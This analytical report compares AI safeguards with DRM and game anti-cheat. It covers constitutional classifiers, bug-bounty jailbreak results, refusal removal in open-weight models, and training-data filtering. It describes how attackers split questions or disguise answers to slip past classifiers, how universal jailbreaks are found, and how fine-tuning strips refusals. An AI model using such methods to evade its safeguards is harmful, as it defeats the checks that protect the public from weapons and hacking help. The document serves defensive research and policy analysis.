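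Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Running them took 23.7% more computation. The improvement is large, but 440 jailbreaks still worked. The test also used fixed texts, whereas a person can see what fails and try something else.

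In the third test, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to make the practical version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another entry borderline because the jailbreak needed changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to one.

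Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have updated them. But real attackers have advantages too, since they aren't limited to a week and don't have to show Anthropic what worked.

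### Judging the whole exchange

Testers kept finding ways past this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to each classifier checking only half of the conversation. Some attackers broke a harmful question into pieces that looked harmless to the first classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the second, which did not have the question.

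These tricks also made the model less useful. On a set of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. So an attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive worse advice than an honest user would. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

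The new version, which Anthropic announced in January 2026, makes three changes. The first is an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. By itself it was effective but needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

To save money, the researchers then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check. The two-stage design, newer models and some engineering improvements together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

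The third change was to use the main model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers at every step. A "linear probe" multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The researchers found the weights by training on labelled examples. They also averaged the scores over several consecutive pieces of text, so that a single odd word wouldn't get a whole answer flagged. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, a probe adds almost no computation.

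In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the original version. The paper's 40-fold saving is larger because it compares the final system with the compute-heavy exchange classifier, not the original version. When run on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of it.

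### How much stronger is it?

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each stage of the redesign. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers |
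|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The successful testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the first version. Only one universal jailbreak beat the exchange classifier, and it reportedly took 100 hours to find. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

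This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final system were no stronger than the first version, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first version's rate, which is somewhat harder to attribute to chance. The data can't show whether the final system is stronger than the two-stage system without probes.

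The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. If that is the average, the formula that Princeton's CITP used for Blu-ray gives a 63% chance, e^(−1,700/3,700), of finding none in 1,700 hours, even without any improvement to the system. The chance is 44% for the 3,000 hours that testers spent on the original prototype. This calculation treats everyone's hours as equally productive, which they aren't, but a few thousand hours of testing can't establish that a system is safe from one skilled person who has a year to work on it.

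The standard may have changed too. For the first two systems, the researchers counted jailbreaks that got all eight answers in half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the other two, they reported that no jailbreak got answers comparable in detail to an unguarded model's, which sounds like a harder standard to meet. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort, though the bounty program had found none.

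### What outside testers found

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find them rose about 40-fold between two generations of models.

At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700. That is close to the $600 that Microsoft wanted each pirate to have to spend to attack the Xbox One. With a universal jailbreak, only one person has to spend the money, and everyone else can use the jailbreak, at least until the provider notices.

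AISI's hours can't be compared directly with those in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some of its enforcement during testing. An equally skilled outsider without this help would probably need longer. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automated searches make human hours a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break.

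The institute also found that protection varied with the provider and the type of harm. Even a single model can be well protected in one respect and poorly in another, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. The model had plenty of knowledge to protect, scoring about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

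SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run before making DNA to order. With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every request. When OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. Previous models had refused all of them with the classifiers off.

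The classifiers hid the weakness from ordinary users, but someone who got past them would have met almost no further resistance. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The repaired model refused every request even with the classifiers off. Stacking safeguards helps only if each would work when the others fail, so testers need to switch them off one at a time.

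OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure the model's own refusals, whereas the figures for Constitutional Classifiers measure a model with classifiers around it, so the results don't show which company's model is better protected.

### Paying for jailbreaks and ranking them

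Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four entrants who beat its public challenge. Participants spent a combined 3,700 hours on it, which works out to about $15 an hour, so most presumably had reasons other than money. Jailbreakers similarly told Inie and colleagues that they were motivated by curiosity and fun. A bounty gives such people somewhere to report a discovery that they might otherwise post online.

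A bounty may have less influence on someone who could make more by selling jailbroken access. Collins and colleagues found that game cheats can pay better than bug bounties, but there is little public evidence on whether the same is true of jailbreaks. A bounty can still hurt sellers if an honest tester reports the jailbreak they rely on, because the provider can then close it for everyone.

The company has to decide which reports matter, and the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about this question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, and that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws it found. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same code.

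Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The draft runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of four things, as Anthropic explains:

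- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The first item depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

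The draft stops scoring a jailbreak if it adds nothing to existing tools. The comparison is sensible, since a safeguard does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But a technique that works on many kinds of request could rate zero if a careful researcher demonstrates it only on trivial ones, even though a criminal might do much more with it. Reviewers can raise a rating at their discretion, and they would need to do so here. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the jailbreak that cost it nineteen days of sales would probably rate at or near the bottom by this standard.

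### Quick fixes and their side effects

A provider can repair a hosted model far faster than AACS LA could revoke a Blu-ray player. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order. The company says it will start deploying preliminary defenses against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and that it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

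Anthropic aimed that classifier at the technique in Amazon's report, but a jailbreaker will try something slightly different. The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues simulated is one way to catch these variations, as long as jailbreaks change gradually.

The quickest way to cover variants of a jailbreak is to block a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Narrowing the classifier takes longer, because the company has to work out which harmless requests it is catching and train it to distinguish them from harmful ones.

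Protection can also get worse when a company releases a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the company tries to prevent this by testing each model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Yet less than three months later, when it built GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened. It responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly solved.

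So a rising trend, like the 40-fold increase AISI measured, may not continue from one release to the next. Game publishers face a milder version of this problem, because an update usually leaves most of the anti-cheat unchanged. A new AI model may respond differently to almost any input, so the company has to check everything again.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

The newest Constitutional Classifiers flag 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in every million. At that rate the average customer would rarely notice a wrongful refusal, but most of the people flagged are probably innocent, since very few users want to build weapons of mass destruction.

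Fable 5 was much more restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the safeguards covered more topics. But it suggests how much a company may be willing to block when it considers a model dangerous.

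Anthropic deliberately draws the boundary so that classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only requests that weren't dangerous anyway. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy people.

Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Questions about a blood test or a school assignment could go to an older, less capable model instead. The company says the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

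In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model. This suggests that most of the blocked requests had been harmless, though Anthropic didn't publish how many were wrongly blocked. The company kept virology, toxicology and molecular design restricted, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

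Better classifiers may not be able to fix this last problem. To develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could look much the same whether it came from a drug company or a poisoner.

Security professionals have a similar difficulty. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. This work uses the same methods as a real attack, and the difference is that the owner has agreed to it. Fable 5's classifiers therefore block penetration testing, along with most other work on exploiting vulnerabilities. They allow debugging, secure coding and the analysis of malware. (They also leave out cheating in games, which Anthropic doesn't count as a cybersecurity risk for this purpose.)

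A wrongful block usually does less harm than a wrongful ban from a game. The user loses one answer, and with Fable 5 they get a reply from another capable model. An AI company can therefore accept a rate of false alarms that would be indefensible if every alarm led to an account ban. But the harm falls heavily on a few professions, which an average over all users doesn't show.

### Deciding whom to trust

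The provider can also use what it knows about the person asking. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge held almost 900 chats each on average, all aimed at getting help with chemical weapons. Outside the challenge, such behavior would stand out. If a provider closed an account after 20 blocked requests, and half of an average participant's chats led to a block, that participant would lose 22 accounts.

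Anthropic said it could do this kind of monitoring in practice but not in the challenge. If it does, the hours that testers needed may understate the difficulty for a criminal, who would have to keep finding new accounts. Monitoring helps much less against people who use a finished jailbreak, because they may need only one or two attempts. There are no good public figures for how many accounts AI companies close over jailbreaks, or how soon the owners return with new ones, so the value of bans mostly has to be inferred.

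Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. OpenAI already looks for groups of accounts involved in the unauthorised use of its models' answers to train competing models. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) covers efforts to investigate and disrupt such coordinated campaigns. The same approach could presumably reveal a group searching for a jailbreak together.

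OpenAI also has a milder option than a ban. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Activision does something similar when it disables a suspected cheater's weapons. A user whom OpenAI flags by mistake is refused some answers but keeps the account.

AI companies block people more openly than game publishers do. Publishers often delay bans and issue them in waves, so that cheat makers can't tell how their cheats were detected. Anthropic tells users immediately when it has blocked a request to Fable 5. This is fairer to honest customers, who can then reword the question or take it elsewhere, but it also lets an attacker see right away whether each attempt was blocked. Delay would make little sense here anyway, because letting someone collect instructions for a weapon while the company gathers evidence is far more dangerous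 than letting a cheater play a few more games.

Companies offer vetted access to professionals whose work looks dangerous. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is open only to approved customers. At first, only a small group of organisations that defend important software had access to Mythos. By November, organisations working in security or biomedical research could apply through two verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its life-sciences model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

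Vetting can establish facts that a classifier can't, such as whether a penetration tester works for a security company. It may also reduce the number of skilled people with a reason to look for jailbreaks, as Microsoft's developer mode probably did for the Xbox One. But vetting takes time, and people who work alone or are just starting out may struggle to prove they qualify.

It also makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. The group that Microsoft sued in 2024 used other customers' credentials to get into AI services, and with a less restricted login, such a group would not need to find a jailbreak. SecureBio therefore argues that a model should still be able to refuse dangerous requests by itself, since a company may switch off the classifiers for trusted users.

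## Open-weight models: safeguards on the user's own machine

The user of an open-weight model decides whether to run the classifiers, a decision the company makes when it hosts its own model. This is the AI case closest to DRM, because the user holds the whole file, the developer can't recall it, and one person who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone.

### What comes with the download

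In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen's coverage of the launch, these included training the model to refuse malicious tasks, screening requests, and monitoring the model's work. Only the refusal training is part of the file that users download, because screening and monitoring normally run as separate programs that users can leave out.

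*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, would help people develop exploits. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

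AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also permanently loses the remedies available to a hosted provider, such as improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. Z.ai can protect its next model better, but the old one will keep working, like a Blu-ray disc sold before a key leaked.

### Removing a model's refusals

Developers usually add refusals late in a model's training, after it has learned most of what it knows. The refusals change what the model will write but leave most of its knowledge in place. Someone who has the parameters can therefore alter them so that the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. Businesses sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they adapt a model to an ordinary task.

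In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably this works by applying nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination. They asked the altered models harmful questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. To exclude attacks that had badly damaged the model, they counted only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

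Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. A convincing answer can still be wrong, especially when it comes from a small model, as most of these were, so the score doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were. But it is strong evidence that a determined user can undo refusal training.

### How many altered models are there?

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for a list of telltale terms, collected everything from 15 prolific accounts, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original models with their safeguards deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers.

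These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, and some uploads may contain the same parameters. The search also missed private copies and other hosting sites.

In late 2025, a programmer released a tool that reduced the work of altering a model to a single command. Uploads of original altered models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338, with more than half of them made with the tool. One account used it on models from 72 families in 79 days. One person's method now works on many companies' models, whereas people cracking Denuvo usually had to start again with each game.

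Taking down the originals does little, because so many copies exist. Three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 uploads, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the models still circulate.

The best download figures are older. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, using data up to March 2025. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The typical one probably had far fewer than the average, since each of the ten most popular had at least 2.5 million. The total is also not the number of people who downloaded the models, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

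The two studies used different methods, so comparing their counts wouldn't show whether the number of altered models has grown. An "uncensored" model may also still refuse some requests. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs summarises, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, were general-purpose chatbots, and only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. New programs started appearing faster in mid-2025, before the one-command tool came out but around the time altered models became easier to install. As with pirated films, use seems to depend more on convenience than on the number of copies available.

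### Training a model to resist changes

Developers want models to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone alters them. One approach simulates such attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after them. Another tries to scramble the model's internal processing whenever it deals with a harmful subject.

Hossain and colleagues included five models with defenses of this kind, all based on a version of Meta's Llama 3. They used the parameters each defense's inventors had published, so they can't have weakened the defenses by rebuilding them badly. All five failed, along with the other models.

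Researchers usually measure this resistance in "steps". In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its parameters. Inventors often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. But according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, even the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

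### Leaving the knowledge out

A different defense is to filter the training data before training the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The simplest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, including many harmless ones. When the researchers had a classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase, the share removed fell to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

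For safety, the researchers tested knowledge that was related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defenses added after their initial training. Training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those added defenses but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

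The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and subjects outside biology. However, all of these models were weak by commercial standards, and none had been trained to hold a conversation. Removing a twelfth of the data could also cause problems that standard tests miss.

Someone who removes a model's refusals gets everything the model already knew. If the model never learned the dangerous information, they need accurate material to train it on, and may need an expert to judge whether the training worked. Valorant's server uses a similar principle when it doesn't send players the positions of hidden opponents. A film studio can't withhold part of a film, because the customer needs all of it, but a model developer can leave out knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, because very few users need it.

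The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 an hour each. The training material is a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. But only one person would have to pay for it, because anyone who taught a model the missing knowledge could share that model.

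Filtering doesn't help much when the user supplies the information. The researchers gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. When the researchers added a defense that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, the model failed even when given the answer. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the text.

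O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could read it without a model's help. That is reassuring if the document answers the question directly, but less so if the user needs ten difficult papers explained and combined, which a more capable model might be able to do.

Filtering looks most promising for rare, specialised knowledge, such as how to modify a virus. Other researchers have had mixed results when they filtered out toxic or abusive text, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which customers want, and because developers can train it directly. Z.ai deliberately improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise.

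### How far behind are open-weight models?

Safeguards on a hosted model matter less once people can download an equally capable model without them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far open-weight models trailed hosted ones on 3 December. For each leading open-weight model, he found when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if every Chinese company stopped publishing its models' parameters, the gap would only about double.

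The gap depends partly on the day someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and its figure for hacking ability comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
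| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up. But the measured gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, then about two months old, on one test of finding known vulnerabilities, yet on Barry's broader measure GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Some open-weight models may look better than they are because developers can prepare for public tests.

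Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January and its safeguards hold for two years. If an open-weight model with the same ability comes out in July, the safeguards have delayed misuse of that ability by six months. After that, they help only with abilities the open model lacks. Making them last three years instead of two wouldn't delay misuse of the original ability any further, though each new hosted model may bring other abilities worth safeguarding.

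In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Defenders with access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong abilities of the same kind available to everyone.

How much such a delay helps depends on whether defenders can use it. Twelve weeks of Denuvo may be enough for a game, but a model's dangerous ability remains dangerous after that. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws, but their customers still have to install the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Defending people against a new virus could take much longer than patching a browser.

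Hosted providers may be able to extend their lead over open-weight models a little. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from abilities extracted from American ones. If so, account controls that stop competitors from collecting a hosted model's answers also delay the open-weight models that would make the hosted model's safeguards less useful.

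### The case for open release

The same committee found that American businesses use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model later. Researchers also need access to a model's parameters for some safety work, including some of AISI's own.

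Open release also helps people whose legitimate work looks suspicious to a classifier. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and developers of open-source software, not only to partners chosen by a few companies. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

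Defenders of open release can also reply that harm depends on more than access to a model, because an attacker also needs a motive, money and often skills that the model lacks. Making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory work as well as instructions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find, without such models, many of the bugs that models like Mythos were finding. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

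I think this reply is right about most altered models, which people seem to use largely for chatting and other ordinary purposes. It gets weaker as models do more of the skilled work, and the $1,000 browser attacks suggest that this is already happening in hacking. Because published parameters can't be recalled, a developer who is unsure can host a model first, watch how people misuse it and publish the parameters later. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access before the public release.

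## Which lessons carry over to model safeguards

Z.ai could change GLM-5.3's safeguards only while it kept the model's parameters private. The table compares the eight cases by whether the defender keeps this kind of control and by what happens when a defense fails.

| Case | Who controls the machine | What one break yields | How fast the defender can respond | Do attackers risk an account? | Harm from one success |
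|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film discs and satellite TV | The viewer | A lasting copy of a film, or channels until the next update | DVD: never. Blu-ray: months, for new discs only. Satellite: as soon as new code is ready | Only if they share a genuine subscription | A lost sale |
| Game consoles | The owner, within limits the maker built in | Homebrew or copied games | Days or weeks for software, never for permanent parts | Yes, if they play online | A lost sale |
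| Denuvo | The player | A lasting copy of a game | Only in later games and updates | No | A lost sale |
| Anti-cheat on the player's PC | The player | Unfair matches until a ban | Hours to months | Yes | A spoiled match |
| Anti-cheat on the server | The publisher | Unfair matches until a ban | At once, though companies often wait | Yes | A spoiled match |
| Publicly shared jailbreaks | The provider | Answers, and a text that others can reuse | Days or weeks after the provider sees it | Yes, but often a free one | Usually small |
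| Hosted models with classifiers | The provider | Answers on the most dangerous subjects | Days or weeks after the provider sees it | Yes | Possibly mass casualties |
| Open-weight models | The user | A lasting copy without safeguards | Never, for a published model | No | Possibly mass casualties, if the model is capable enough |

Judging by the first four comparisons, a hosted model is most like an online game, and an open-weight model is most like a film disc. The last column has no equivalent in games or films, so a method that works well enough for a game may be inadequate for an AI model.

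### Keep checks on the server

Valorant's server doesn't send players the positions of hidden opponents. World of Tanks does much the same, which makes wallhacks difficult to write, according to *GAN-Aimbots* (2022). Alangari and Alharbi include ratings of anti-cheat methods, out of 4. Not trusting the player's PC, which is the approach these servers take, scores 4 for resistance to tampering but only 2 for ease of implementation and 2 for low overhead. For resistance to tampering, a kernel-level driver scores 3 and looking for known cheat programs scores 1. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

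A hosted model benefits in the same way, because users can't delete a classifier that runs on the provider's computers. But Valorant's server can work out from a map whether a player should see an opponent, while an AI provider has to judge from the text, and perhaps the account's history, whether someone should get an answer. A jailbreaker can therefore get past the check with misleading input, without tampering with the classifier.

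The provider also has more to check when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that the final response can look safe even if an attacker has compromised the agent's planning, memory or use of tools. A provider would therefore need to check what the agent does along the way, much as Valorant's server controls every movement during a match, not just the final score.

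Server-side checks don't help if people can get the same ability from a model they run themselves, so these checks mainly protect abilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

### Shorten the working life of breaks

A company that sees one new jailbreak can use it to block many similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models:

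1. The defender sees one successful example of each kind.
2. Another language model tries to write 1,000 variations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The defender retrains a classifier on the examples, the variations and ordinary harmless messages.

Retraining the classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Across both tests, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier learned only from the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it also learned from variations of them.

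The classifier refused few additional harmless messages. But the harmless messages used to train and test it came from the same collection, so it might make more mistakes with a company's real customers.

The simulation by Piet and colleagues showed that responding quickly to new jailbreaks is clearly better than leaving a classifier unchanged. But a company can't respond to a jailbreak it hasn't seen, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design jailbreaks to get around it.

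A weakness can last a long time even after it becomes well known. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 22 months, users could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models with one simple phrase. Overriding developers' instructions is a different problem from getting a model's help with a weapon.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that repairing the classifier afterwards may be too late if one answer can directly cause serious harm. A fast repair is more useful when an attacker needs the model's help repeatedly over weeks.

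### Raise the price of attack

Collins and colleagues found that cheats cost more in games with stronger anti-cheat. The best comparable evidence for AI comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for which Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026. They work with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

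| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The researchers estimate that breaking some leading models costs more than a hundred times as much as breaking others. They used widely available techniques and ran the same tests on every model, so the difference is good evidence that companies can make attacks much more expensive.

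The other two models may still be vulnerable, even though none of the 1,000 sampled combinations worked on them. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random sample was representative, up to about 0.3% of these, or 300,000, could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that keep adjusting a jailbreak in response to the model's answers.

If jailbreaking one company's model is expensive, attackers may switch to another company's. A cheat for Battlefield is useless in Valorant, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can get them from any model capable of writing them. Attackers therefore need to pay only the lowest price among all capable models. After one person finds a jailbreak, others may pay nothing, because the finder can give it away.

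How well expense deters attackers also depends on their motives. Microsoft could compare the cost of hacking an Xbox with the cost of ten games, because most pirates want to save money. Someone planning a mass killing doesn't have that motive, so making a safeguard harder or more expensive to bypass would stop them only if they ran out of money, skill or patience.

### Give legitimate users a permitted route

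The Xbox One's developer mode, an official way to run homebrew, probably reduced the number of skilled people trying to hack the console. AI companies have another reason to offer a similar option, because blocking legitimate users can leave other people less safe. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes an incident in which users of one closed model unintentionally launched a serious cyberattack. Guardrails then prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, who used an open-weight model instead. A company under attack can't wait several days for a provider to approve its application, so providers have to vet companies before an emergency.

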